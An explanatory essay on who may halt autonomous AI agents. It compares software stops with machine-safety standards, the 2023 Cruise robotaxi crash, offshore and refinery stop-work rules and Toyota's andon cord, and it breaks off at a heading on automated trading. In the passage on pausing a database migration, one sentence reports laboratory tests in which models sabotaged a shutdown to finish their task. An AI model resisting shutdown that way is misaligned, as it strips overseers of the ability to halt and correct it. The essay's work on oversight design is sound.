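# Stop authority in human-AI teams: who may halt an autonomous agent

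## What is stop authority, and who could hold it?

Stop authority is the recognised right to halt a system that is acting on its own. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence, and railways, chemical plants and escalators all have rules about who may stop them. It now matters in practice for AI because companies use AI agents, which are programs that pay bills, change files and send messages with little supervision. Several people may have some claim to stop such an agent, and the person with the best claim often lacks the means to do so.

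In a hypothetical case, a company has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices overnight. At nine one evening, an accounts clerk sees from the bank statement that the agent is paying a batch of invoices the company settled last week. She has no account on the system that runs the agent. The engineer who can end the process is asleep with his phone off. Company policy lets the finance manager order a stop, but the finance manager is at dinner and doesn't know anything is wrong, so the payments continue.

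The company has everything it needs to stop the payments, but these things are divided among three people. The clerk knows about the danger, the manager has stop authority, and the engineer has stop capacity, the practical means of making a halt take effect (here, a password and some idea of which process to end). Money keeps leaving the account until the clerk finds the manager and persuades her that the statement means what it seems to mean, the manager wakes the engineer, and the engineer ends the process.

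The right fix depends on which piece is missing. If the company gives the clerk a password without permission to use it, she can end the run but may have to answer for it, which is a good reason not to. Permission is no use to her without a password. An alarm that wakes the engineer alerts someone who is able to stop the run, but he still has to guess whether he may act without the manager. Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, regards this division of knowledge, capacity and permission among different people as the central legal problem with AI agents in *The Law of Stop*. Perez adds that motive can also be missing, because the party that profits from continued operation may not want to interrupt it. In the example, the suppliers have been paid twice, so they have little reason to call.

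### Agents, halts and requests for help

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, over several steps, with limited supervision. Its tools distinguish it from an ordinary chatbot. With access to a bank's software, for example, an agent can pay an invoice instead of only describing how to. There is no sharp line between the two. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It rises with how difficult the system's achievable goals are, how complex an environment it can work in, how well it copes with the unexpected, and how far it gets without a person's help.

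An agent consists of a language model, which only produces output, and an ordinary program around the model, which holds the passwords and carries things out. When the model's output contains a request to pay an invoice, no money moves until the program sends the payment. Perez concludes that a person can stop the program by conventional means, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. The clerk therefore needs to reach somebody who controls the program and doesn't have to persuade the model.

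In a halt, someone or something else interrupts a running agent. In a request for help, the agent stops itself to ask a person for information, a choice or permission. If the invoice agent had paused at the first duplicate and messaged the clerk, that would have been a request for help, and it would not have mattered that the engineer was asleep. A request for help works only if the agent itself detects the problem, whereas a halt requires someone outside to notice in time and be able to act.

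People can also supervise an agent in two ways. Under approval before action, the agent waits for a person's consent before each consequential step. Under monitoring with a veto, the agent proceeds unless a person intervenes. The two differ in their default, which is what the agent does when nobody instructs it. People disagree about which default is better, since a needless stop can do harm too. The company in the example had chosen monitoring with a veto, probably without thinking of it in those terms, but then had nobody watching the agent.

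Most real arrangements mix the two. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, advises organisations to define significant checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. The agent may run freely between checkpoints.

### The possible holders

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties to an agent's work: the developer, the deployer and the user. They also mention the companies that run the computers and the outsiders the agent deals with. A fuller list has eight candidates for stop authority, who differ in what they know and which controls they can reach.

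- The user, the person who gives the agent its task, sees its messages and whatever progress display the product offers, and can reach the controls in that display, which may include a stop button or may amount to a chat box.
- The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, sees the effects on its own business and can cut off the agent's tools or shut down the server on which the program runs, but it cannot inspect the model.
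- The developer, the company that builds the model, knows most about how the model behaves in general and rather little about any one customer's invoices. It can stop the model from answering, which leaves the deployer's program running.
- The cloud provider sees accounts and traffic on its machines, with little idea of what the work is for, and can switch off the server underneath the agent.
- A bystander may see the harm before anyone else and usually can reach nothing. Perez's example is a child alone in a kitchen while an agent overheats a connected oven: the child has no account, and the oven has no mechanical button.
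- A regulator sees mainly what companies report to it, and it reaches the agent by ordering one of them to act.
- Another machine, such as a monitoring program, receives the signals its builders connected to it and can operate the switches they gave it.
- The agent itself has a detailed record of its own steps and can issue no further actions, but it has no general way to call back a payment it has already sent.

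The agent itself can hold a limited stop authority. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) sets out a scale of autonomy from zero to five, and at level three the agent can decide when to transfer control back to a human.

One company can hold several of these positions or share one with other companies. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that a software firm builds on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI is the developer, and it is also a deployer because it runs the model and connects it to tools. The software firm is a deployer too, because it builds the interface and writes the standing instructions. The user is a customer who wants a meeting arranged. A rule that "the deployer may halt the agent" would leave the two firms to work out which of them had that authority. IMDA says that accountability becomes diffuse when many actors are involved with an agent,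 and it wants organisations to define the responsibilities of each party, including outside vendors.

Outsiders can sometimes prevent the harm without stopping the agent. In another of Shavit and colleagues' examples, a user outside Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the deployer could have required explicit approval, and the user could have declined to delegate the purchasing. The airline could also have required a human to consent to the sale. In the invoice case, the bank can likewise protect the money by refusing the payments, even if the agent keeps trying to send them.

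### Perez's four questions

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a single act with a single device, and proposes four questions to ask about any arrangement for stopping something. All four are easy to answer for an escalator, but not for the invoice agent.

Perez uses the term "technical affordances" for the question of what can be stopped, which includes where the stop applies, how fast it works, who can operate it and what damage it may do. An escalator has one mechanism and a red button beside it, but for an agent Perez counts at least six places to intervene: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms typically control them. Even in the small invoice case, the engineer could either end the process or revoke the agent's access to the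 bank and let it continue its other work.

Interruption authority determines who may stop the agent, under what conditions, and whose objections they may override. Anyone present may press the escalator's stop button, but there is a penalty for misuse. Some hazardous industries have stop-work authority, a policy that lets any worker stop a task they believe is unsafe. The invoice company gave the right to only one manager.

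Perez calls the evidence that justifies a stop an epistemic trigger. On an escalator, the trigger is somebody falling. One payment that looks like a duplicate may be proper, because a supplier can send two invoices for the same amount in the same week. Forty such payments are much stronger evidence for a stop. The company needs to set a threshold somewhere in between, or the clerk and the manager will have to argue about whether to stop the agent. Perez also describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time. A threshold for individual actions would miss that agent, because no single step would justify a stop.

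Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts, and it is easy to confuse with authority. A railway passenger may pull the alarm, and the driver and controllers then judge what to do about it, so the passenger's knowledge counts even though the passenger doesn't run the railway. The invoice company could similarly leave the decision with the manager but require somebody to reply to any clerk's report within ten minutes. At present, nobody has to act on the clerk's reading of a bank statement, which seems a worse defect than her lack of a password.

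The four questions are about stopping an agent. Who holds restart authority, the right to let halted work resume, must be decided separately. For example, an engineer may end a process at midnight, and a scheduler may start it again at six.

### Five roles for the user

Perez's questions apply to every possible holder of stop authority. A narrower scheme, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), covers only the user and how much initiative the user keeps. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and places them in a tradition that began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment.

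Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision, while a far more powerful one may have to consult its user constantly. This distinction is useful for stop authority because an agent's tools determine how much harm it can do if someone halts it late, and its level of autonomy determines how often a person has a chance to step in.

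| User's role | Who plans the work | What brings the user in | How the user can interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Every action needs the user's request or approval | Withhold the request or the approval |
| Collaborator | User and agent together | Either can pass work to the other | Take over the agent's work at any point |
| Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | The agent asks for expertise and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes |
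| Approver | The agent | The agent meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Refuse approval |
| Observer | The agent | Nothing, though the user can read the activity logs | Use the emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues run one example through all five levels to show that the agent itself need not change. In the example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. A user acting as an operator does the research and gets suggestions from the agent, such as search terms after opening a browser or lines of code after opening a dataset. This agent hardly needs halting, because it does nothing until the user acts. A user acting as a collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, does the data analysis and leaves the reading to the agent. If the agent keeps repeating the same search for papers, the user takes that task back.

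At the next level, the agent takes the initiative and the user acts as a consultant. The agent works through the plan on its own and asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can still pause it and send comments, but may be unable to take over the work. Requests for help, previously occasional interruptions, are now the normal way the two communicate, and the agent largely decides when to make them.

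An approver has less authority than the name suggests, because they approve only what the agent brings forward or what they thought to list before the work began, while an operator approves everything. For example, a consultant might be asked what a report should look like, but an approver sees a format the agent has already picked and can accept or reject it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard for an agent to determine reliably which actions are consequential. If the agent overlooks a consequential action that the user didn't list, it won't ask for approval, and the user loses authority over that action without noticing.

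An observer has the most basic form of monitoring with a veto. They can read the agent's logs but cannot correct its course, and their only control shuts off all of its activity. A user who dislikes one step in the research must either tolerate it or end the whole job. Feng and colleagues leave some questions open, including what should happen after someone uses the shutoff.

The scheme gives the clerk no role, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may even be another AI agent, and the clerk requested nothing. Suppose the finance manager set the invoice agent to ask her about any payment above £10,000, which makes her an approver, and every duplicate is for less. The agent would not ask her about the duplicates, and it would be working exactly as its designers intended. By choosing the level, the designers also decided how much stop authority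 the manager would have, and they gave the clerk none.

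## What happens when an agent is stopped partway through a task?

Suppose the accounts clerk reaches the engineer at ten o'clock, and the engineer ends the invoice agent's process. Payments the bank has already accepted stay paid. Another may be on its way, and the company has no record of whether the bank received it. The agent can't send any more money, but someone still has to check what state it left the accounts in. Engineers of industrial machinery have worked on this problem for decades, and their standards treat how a machine stops separately from who stops it.

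### How machines stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, calls this an uncontrolled stop. The machine coasts until friction or a mechanical brake halts it.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brings itself to rest, then cuts it.
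- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the same three categories from NFPA 79, an American standard for industrial machines. Cutting the power at once is probably the safest choice for a slow conveyor belt, but a heavy spinning drum without power may coast for a minute when its own motor could have braked it in a few seconds. If the power stays on, however, the machine can move again while someone is reaching into it.

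The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the rules for emergency stops in standard 13850. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) allowed only category 0 or category 1 emergency stops and left the choice between them to a risk assessment of the particular machine. Its replacement, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function of the machine, but it may not interfere with the release of trapped people or with fire suppression.

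The stop then holds until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may work before then. The reset itself must not start the machine, only make a start possible. Under the 2006 edition, a person could reset the stop only at the place where somebody had triggered it, and if people had pressed buttons in three places, all three needed resetting. If the control was a long rope beside the machine, someone had to inspect the machinery along the rope's whole length to find out why somebody had pulled it. These precautions are sensible because a colleague might be caught in the machinery at the far end.

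ISO also requires that the stop create no additional hazards and that people be able to decide to use it without first considering its effects. The designer therefore has to consider them in advance. For example, a magnetic chuck is an electromagnet that holds a piece of steel in place while a machine grinds or cuts it. If the emergency stop cut every circuit, the chuck could release the steel while it was still spinning, so ISO notes that such equipment may have to keep running.

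### Safe states

Perez notes that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Some reactions give off heat, so a pump circulates cooling water around the vessel. If someone cuts all the power, the pump stops but the chemicals keep reacting. The temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction, and pressure builds until a relief valve opens or the vessel bursts. Operators therefore need a sequenced shutdown, in which they first stop feeding in fresh chemicals, keep the cooling on until the reaction has died down, then lower the pressure, and switch the pump off last.

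The sequence ends in a safe state, which means people can leave the halted system without it causing further harm. An escalator is normally safe once it stands still. Switching off the reactor is dangerous while its contents are hot, and an aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands. The surroundings matter too, since a stationary car is safe in a car park but dangerous on a level crossing. The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to a "halt in a safe state", but Perez complains that such provisions rarely specify what counts as one.

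### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Designers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its journey. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the term overstates how safe that state is. He points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

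On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco with nobody aboard when a human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into its path. Koopman reconstructed the next nine seconds from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The times run from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

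- 0 seconds: the car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly classifies the collision as a side impact.
- 0.23 seconds: the left front wheel runs over her.
- 1.78 seconds: the car comes to a stop.
- 1.83 seconds: the car starts moving again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath.
- 3.8 seconds: the left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement.
- 5.8 seconds: the wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode, which slows the car gradually.
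- 8.8 seconds: the car stops for good.

The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

The official accounts agree on how the car came to move again after it stopped. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the federal road safety regulator, explains that after a collision the software chose whether to pull out of traffic or stay put, based on who else was involved, where the impact fell and how severe it seemed. The software misread this impact as a lateral one and chose to pull over. The recall covered the software in 950 cars, and Cruise reported that with the update the car would have remained stationary. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District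 of California, says that the car stopped, failed to detect the woman beneath it, and then tried to reach the side of the road.

Koopman wants to change the rule about pulling over as well as fix the sensor failure. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, and that a brief wait for remote staff is worth the obstruction to traffic. There is a decent argument for pulling over, since another driver can run into a car standing in a traffic lane at night. But this car had braked for an object that it could not classify and that its software presumed might be a person, and it had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away. The timings also support his argument. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, and one of them saw that it "was already pulling over to the side", according to the law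 firm's investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. A wait of perhaps ten seconds might have kept the pedestrian from being dragged.

The brief first stop also confused the people describing the crash. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff, who didn't yet know about the second movement, drafted a statement for reporters saying the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. Many of their colleagues knew about the second movement by the time Cruise sent its first written report to the federal regulator later that day, but the report left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Koopman recommends assuming that even the investigation reports present the company as favourably as possible, though the sequence of movements comes from the car's own data.

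### Where a stop can act on a software agent

A software agent that pays invoices has no momentum or hot chemicals, but it may still be unsafe after a stop, because stopping it at one point can leave other parts of its work running. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which take away some of its permissions or tools. The table lists stops ranging from one that ends a single action to one that ends every copy of the agent.

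| Where the stop acts | What ends | What can survive | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | The request, if it has not yet arrived | A message or payment that another service has accepted | The user or deployer, through the agent's program |
| The current turn | The model's output and any new tool calls | Commands already running in the background, half-edited files | The user |
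| The session and its sub-agents | The agent's whole task, with any helpers in the same program | Helpers and queued jobs on other machines | The user or deployer |
| Credentials | New logins to the service concerned | Copied tokens, connections already open | The deployer's administrator, or the service that issued the credentials |
| The computing process | The program and everything in its memory | Half-written files, jobs already handed to other programs | The deployer's engineers or the cloud provider |
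| The whole fleet | Every copy that the switch reaches | Whatever each copy left unfinished, and copies that other firms run | The deployer for its own agents, the developer for access to the model |

When the invoice agent's program cancels a tool call that requests a payment, it can't tell from the lack of a reply whether the request never reached the bank or the bank paid and its confirmation was lost. If the program sends the request again after a restart, the supplier may be paid twice. The usual protection is to give every payment a unique reference so that the bank can recognise and refuse a repeat.

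A product's stop button normally acts on the current turn, which is everything an agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a typical case. Its entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents, records that the user can pause or stop it at any time. By default the agent can only read, and it needs approval to edit files or run commands. It can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. These limits help with stopping because they restrict where a half-finished change can be.

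The entry does not cover what happens to a command already running when the user presses stop. Other products seem no better documented. Perez cites the 2025 edition of the index, which examined thirty agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. Developers disclosed almost nothing about stop features. A company choosing an agent may therefore have to halt it on a test system to learn what it leaves behind.

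Some agents start sub-agents to do parts of a job. Sub-agents that run inside the same program as the agent end when the program does, but those on another server can keep working after the agent has ended. Whoever ends the agent's session needs a list of everything the agent started, stored somewhere other than in its own memory.

**Credentials.** Revoking the agent's access works even when nobody can find the process, which is useful in an emergency, but it may not take effect immediately. Many services issue a token, a string of characters that acts as a temporary key. A service that checks only whether a token is genuine and unexpired will accept it until it expires, even if an administrator has closed the account. Changing a database password may also leave existing connections open. Revocation can create the reactor operator's problem too, because an agent that has lost its access can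 no longer finish or undo what it was doing.

Operating systems offer two ways to end a program. A request to terminate lets the program clean up first, much like a category 1 stop, while a kill ends it immediately, like category 0. Neither comes with ISO's rule about restarting. Many servers run a supervisor, a small program that restarts anything that ends unexpectedly, on the assumption that it crashed. A supervisor can't always distinguish a killed agent from a crashed one, so the engineer has to switch off the supervisor first, or it may restart the agent almost immediately.

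Stopping every copy of an agent at once interrupts each one at a different point in its work. A copy that is drafting a memo loses very little, while another may be halfway through changing a customer's records. This disruption gives companies a reason to hesitate, but hesitating can also do harm if all the copies share a defect. Cruise didn't pause its whole driverless fleet until 26 October 2023, more than three weeks after a crash involving one of its cars and two days after California suspended its permits. By then Cruise had estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Koopman thinks the company should have paused the fleet immediately after the crash.

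### Halting a database migration at step 6

The choice of method matters most when the agent is in the middle of something. Suppose an online shop stores one address for each customer and wants to allow several. It gives an agent a database migration, which moves the existing data into a new arrangement, in ten steps:

1. Back up the database.
2. Close the shop to customers.
3. Switch off the nightly job that sends invoices.
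4. Create a new table for addresses.
5. Add a field to each order that can point to the new table.
6. Copy 400,000 addresses into the new table, in batches of 10,000.
7. Check that the old and new addresses match.
8. Switch the shop's software to the new table.
9. Delete the old addresses.
10. Turn the invoice job back on and reopen the shop.

Each batch in step 6 is a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. An engineer sees something odd in the logs and decides to halt the agent during the twenty-fourth batch, when it has written 4,000 of the batch's 10,000 addresses.

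When someone kills the process, the database detects the lost connection and discards the 4,000 addresses. The new table holds 230,000 addresses, and the other 170,000 are only in the old one. The database prevents any record from being half-written, but if the agent had been editing ordinary files, the kill could have left one cut off in the middle. Perez cites a survey of agent security reporting that many deployed agents lack transactional safeguards or any means of rollback.

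The shop is also still closed and the invoice job is still off, and no program will reverse either change. If the agent kept its progress notes only in memory, those are lost too, and the engineer must work out from the database how far the agent got.

**If the agent finishes the transaction before pausing**, its program writes the remaining 6,000 addresses, records that batch 25 comes next, and waits. The copying stops at exactly 240,000 addresses, so it is clear where to resume, but 6,000 of those changes are made after somebody has said stop. They hardly matter here, even if the addresses are wrong, because nothing reads the new table yet. If each copied address also triggered an email to the customer, killing the process would be better.

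The batch size determines how long the program takes to stop. Perez observes that the physics of braking fixes a train's stopping time and that no rule can shorten it. The shop's engineer, by contrast, could have shortened the wait by making the batches smaller, or lengthened it by copying all 400,000 addresses in one transaction, which would have had to finish before the program could stop. A pause also depends on the program responding to the request, and in some laboratory tests models have sabotaged a shutdown to complete their task.

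In a **rollback**, the agent or a separate program deletes the copied addresses, removes the new field and table, turns the invoice job back on and reopens the shop. This option requires the most further action from a system that somebody has just decided not to trust, although it sounds the most cautious because it returns everything to where it began. If the agent's record of its own steps is wrong, the rollback may delete the wrong thing, just as the Cruise car pulled over because it had misread the collision. Rolling back also destroys the evidence of whatever looked odd in the logs.

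For this halt, finishing the batch and then pausing looks best, but pausing alone doesn't leave the system in a safe state, because a closed shop loses money all night. The old addresses are intact and the shop's software still uses them, so the engineer can turn the invoice job on, reopen the shop and leave the half-filled table for someone to inspect in the morning. Customers may then change addresses the agent has already copied, so whoever resumes the migration should restart step 6.

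ISO requires that nobody need consider the effects of an emergency stop before using it. To meet that requirement, the shop would have to decide in advance what a halt does at each of the ten steps, so that an engineer doesn't have to work it out at two in the morning. The answer depends on the step. After step 8, the shop's software depends on the new table, so if the check in step 7 found no errors, the shortest route to a safe state is to leave the old addresses undeleted, turn the invoice job on and reopen, rather than reverse the earlier steps.

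## How do hazardous industries decide who may stop the work?

The engineer who halted the database migration looked after the system and could reach its controls. On a drilling platform or in a refinery, the first person to see a danger is often someone else, perhaps a contractor in his first week who doesn't run the equipment and is reluctant to annoy the people who do. Hazardous industries have reached quite different answers on whether he may stop the work.

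### Stop-work authority as a procedure

Many employers let a worker who notices a danger stop the work, under a policy called stop-work authority. *Stop-work authority*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine Safety+Health, recommends that such a policy cover everyone on a site, including contractors and visitors. The usual sequence is to stop the work, discuss the reason, notify a supervisor, correct the problem and resume. A fuller version starts with noticing the danger and ends with the company learning from what happened.

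Suppose a crew on an offshore platform is about to lift a pump by crane, and a painter who works for a contractor sees that the sling has frayed.

1. Notice: the painter sees the fraying and recognises it as a reason to stop.
2. Stop: he signals to the crane operator, who sets the pump back on the deck.
3. Notify: he tells the crew what he saw, and one of them calls the supervisor.
4. Assess: the supervisor and a specialist in lifting gear examine the sling.
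5. Correct: the specialist fetches a sound one.
6. Resume: whoever holds restart authority lets the lift go ahead.
7. Review: the company finds out how a worn sling got back into the store, and warns its other crews.

The painter's part ends at step 3. He doesn't have to be right about the sling, because people who know more about slings will examine it before anything moves again. If he was wrong, the crew has lost ten minutes. It is therefore reasonable to let people with little training stop the work. Michael Gentry, a safety executive at a drilling and environmental services firm, told Safety+Health that his company's message is "When in doubt, stop and review". The correction can also be quick, such as moving a tripping hazard, an example given by Todd Forry, who heads an oil and gas safety group in Wyoming.

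The painter does need to know in advance what counts as a reason to stop work. Bill Petersen, safety director of a construction company, thinks a stop-work policy depends above all on making that clear and on assuring workers that neither the company nor their colleagues will punish them for stopping.

### The offshore rules

Stop-work policies are voluntary for most American employers, but operators of oil and gas facilities in US federal waters must have one. Section 250.1930 of the federal regulations gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or decline a task when an imminent risk or danger exists. Ken Hurwitz writes in *Offshore* magazine that the requirement dates from April 2013, and that American law fixes the details while regimes elsewhere are looser.

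The definition of that danger covers any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, which is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. A worker who sees oil about to reach the sea can therefore stop the job even if nobody is likely to get hurt.

The rule lets anyone call a stop and requires everyone who hears of it to comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure that the work stops in a safe and orderly way, so the painter who calls the stop doesn't need to understand cranes. Only the holder of "ultimate work authority" can let the job resume.

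Section 250.1931 requires the operating company to designate one person with this authority for each facility. When a mobile drilling rig is attached to a platform or works close beside it, one person must hold the authority over the whole operation. Otherwise a rig manager and a platform manager, who may work for different companies, could give contradictory orders or each leave the decision to the other. Everyone must know who holds the authority at all times, including when it passes to somebody else, whereas at the invoice company nobody took over the finance manager's authority when she went out to dinner.

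In an emergency, the holder may take whatever action they judge most effective. The company must also train every new arrival in the stop-work procedure, go over it at safety meetings, and include it in each job safety analysis, the crew's written review of hazards before a task.

### The right to refuse, and California's refinery rule

Elsewhere in American industry, workers without such a policy have a much narrower right. The leading case began at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, where a wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors. In June 1974 a maintenance worker fell through the screen and died. Twelve days later a foreman told two other workers to work on a section of the old screen. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and gave them written reprimands.

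In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the federal regulation that protected the two men. A worker may refuse a task if he reasonably believes it could kill or seriously injure him, if there is no time to get an inspector, and if he has no reasonable alternative. The Court pointed out that this takes little power from the employer. The regulation did not let the men make Whirlpool repair the screen or order anyone else off it, and a worker who refuses risks a court later finding that he acted unreasonably.

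Refusing work therefore protects the worker who refuses but leaves the hazard in place. In a refinery this can be nearly useless, because staying away from a leaking pipe does not stop the leak. Perez sees the same division in refineries as with AI agents, because federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", while the employee who notices the danger can only stop his own work.

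California tried to close this gap after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. A vapour cloud engulfed nineteen employees, who narrowly avoided serious injury, according to the *Board Action Report* (2026) from the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment. Workers had known about the kind of corrosion that caused the fire, and some had written industry papers about it. According to a legislative analysis in CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026), the board found that managers largely ignored the workers' concerns, and employees had told a state investigator in 2011 that "operators get ignored".

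The state adopted a new refinery standard in 2017. Its stop-work provisions, in the version from the California Department of Industrial Relations, require each refinery to recognise three powers:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend to the operator in charge of a unit that it shut down a process partly or completely, because of a process safety hazard.
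- The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown.

The second power lets employees recommend a shutdown even if they are not in danger themselves and the hazard, such as a corroding pipe, poses no immediate threat to life. The decision belongs to the operator, because the operator knows the order in which to shut down the unit. The employer must document every recommendation, whether or not the operator follows it, so an operator who keeps the unit running does so against a written warning. This gives employees a good deal more than the Richmond workers had. The stop-work clause sets no deadline for answering a recommendation. Employees can also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must reply in writing within thirty days, but that is too slow if a vessel is already overheating.

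Oil companies have contested the standard since 2019, when their California lobby, the Western States Petroleum Association, sued over it. The regulators settled in 2024 by agreeing to propose amendments, mostly to definitions, hazard analysis, and the role of workers' representatives in safety reviews, according to *Refinery and chemical plants* (California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, 2026). Unions feared a broader weakening of the standard and backed SB 966, a bill to write the existing stop-work and participation rules into statute. In *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a local United Steelworkers leader complained that the right to refuse deadly work has to be written into a regulation in this industry.

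The bill passed the state Senate by 30 votes to 9 in May 2026, then went to the Assembly's inactive file on 31 August. Gruenberg (2026) reports in *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans*, an article for the pro-union *People's World*, that the state's safety standards board voted unanimously against the amendments on 18 September. The 2017 rules stay in place for now, but the association kept the option of renewing its lawsuits. It said it objected to a clause in the bill that lets unions choose the workers' representatives, and it called most of the rest redundant. The three stop-work powers therefore seem less controversial than the fight over them suggests.

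### Anyone, an operator, a network, or a cord

An escalator needs none of these arrangements, because anyone nearby can see the hazard and stopping it usually makes people safer. People can still misuse the button, and London's railway byelaws provide for a fine for stopping an escalator when there is no emergency. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

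Letting anyone stop the work also makes it hard to hold anybody responsible. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), a man fell when a department-store escalator stopped suddenly. Maryland's highest court refused to infer that the store was at fault, because any passer-by could have pressed the stop button and nobody could establish who had. The same problem would arise if many employees could stop an agent through a shared login, although software makes it easy to give each employee a separate account.

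At a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause a release, the law restricts the shutdown to trained operators. The plant can also be stopped automatically by what Perez describes as a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors and valves that takes the plant to a safe state when a measurement such as pressure crosses a threshold. Engineers commonly design it to do the same when it loses power or signal, so the automatic stop doesn't depend on anyone being awake, though it does depend on sound software. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later known as Triton, that an attacker had built to reprogram the controllers in this kind of system. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

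A government's power to stop work at a plant depends on the statute. A US federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency may issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, if going to court is impractical. The EU's Seveso Directive is the strongest of the three because it requires member states to prohibit an establishment from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

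Railways also divide the authority, because a halted train becomes an obstacle to the trains behind it. A passenger who smells smoke knows something the driver doesn't, while the driver knows where the train is and the controllers know what else is on the line. Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1868 required trains on long non-stop journeys to give passengers a way to communicate with the staff, but it did not give them a brake.

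The London Underground still works this way between stations. A passenger who pulls the alarm alerts the driver, and the train normally continues to the next platform. It keeps going because an ambulance crew would find it hard to reach a train in a tunnel, and frightened people who climbed out might step onto live rails. On some other railways, pulling the alarm applies the brakes directly. The choice between these designs depends on where the train is likely to be.

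Workers on Toyota's assembly lines use the same cord to call for help and to stop the line. A worker who finds a problem, such as a bolt that won't seat, pulls the andon cord above the line. A light comes on over the workstation, a tune plays, and the team leader walks over while the line keeps moving. If they solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point, usually the end of that workstation's stretch of line, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, the line stops when the car reaches that point.

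The first pull is therefore a request for help, and it stops the line only if the help doesn't succeed in time. Nobody has to make a second decision to stop, and the worker needn't be sure the problem is serious or persuade anyone else that it is. If a pull stopped the line at once, he would have to weigh his doubt about a bolt against everyone else's idle time, and he would probably let some bad bolts go by. Instead, a pull usually takes a minute of the team leader's attention.

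Stopping the line at the fixed point also lets the other workers finish their tasks on the cars in front of them, so no door is left half-fitted. This is like finishing a batch of addresses before pausing. The cord is too slow for a worker whose sleeve is caught in the machinery, so a factory also needs ordinary emergency stops.

This arrangement would transfer fairly easily to the invoice agent. If the agent found a payment that might be a duplicate, it could message the finance manager and keep working on other invoices. The program around it could hold the doubtful payment and halt the run at a set time if nobody had replied. The andon cord's designers decided in advance what would happen if nobody responded, whereas with an ordinary request for help, somebody still has to decide what an unanswered message means.

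### Automated trading

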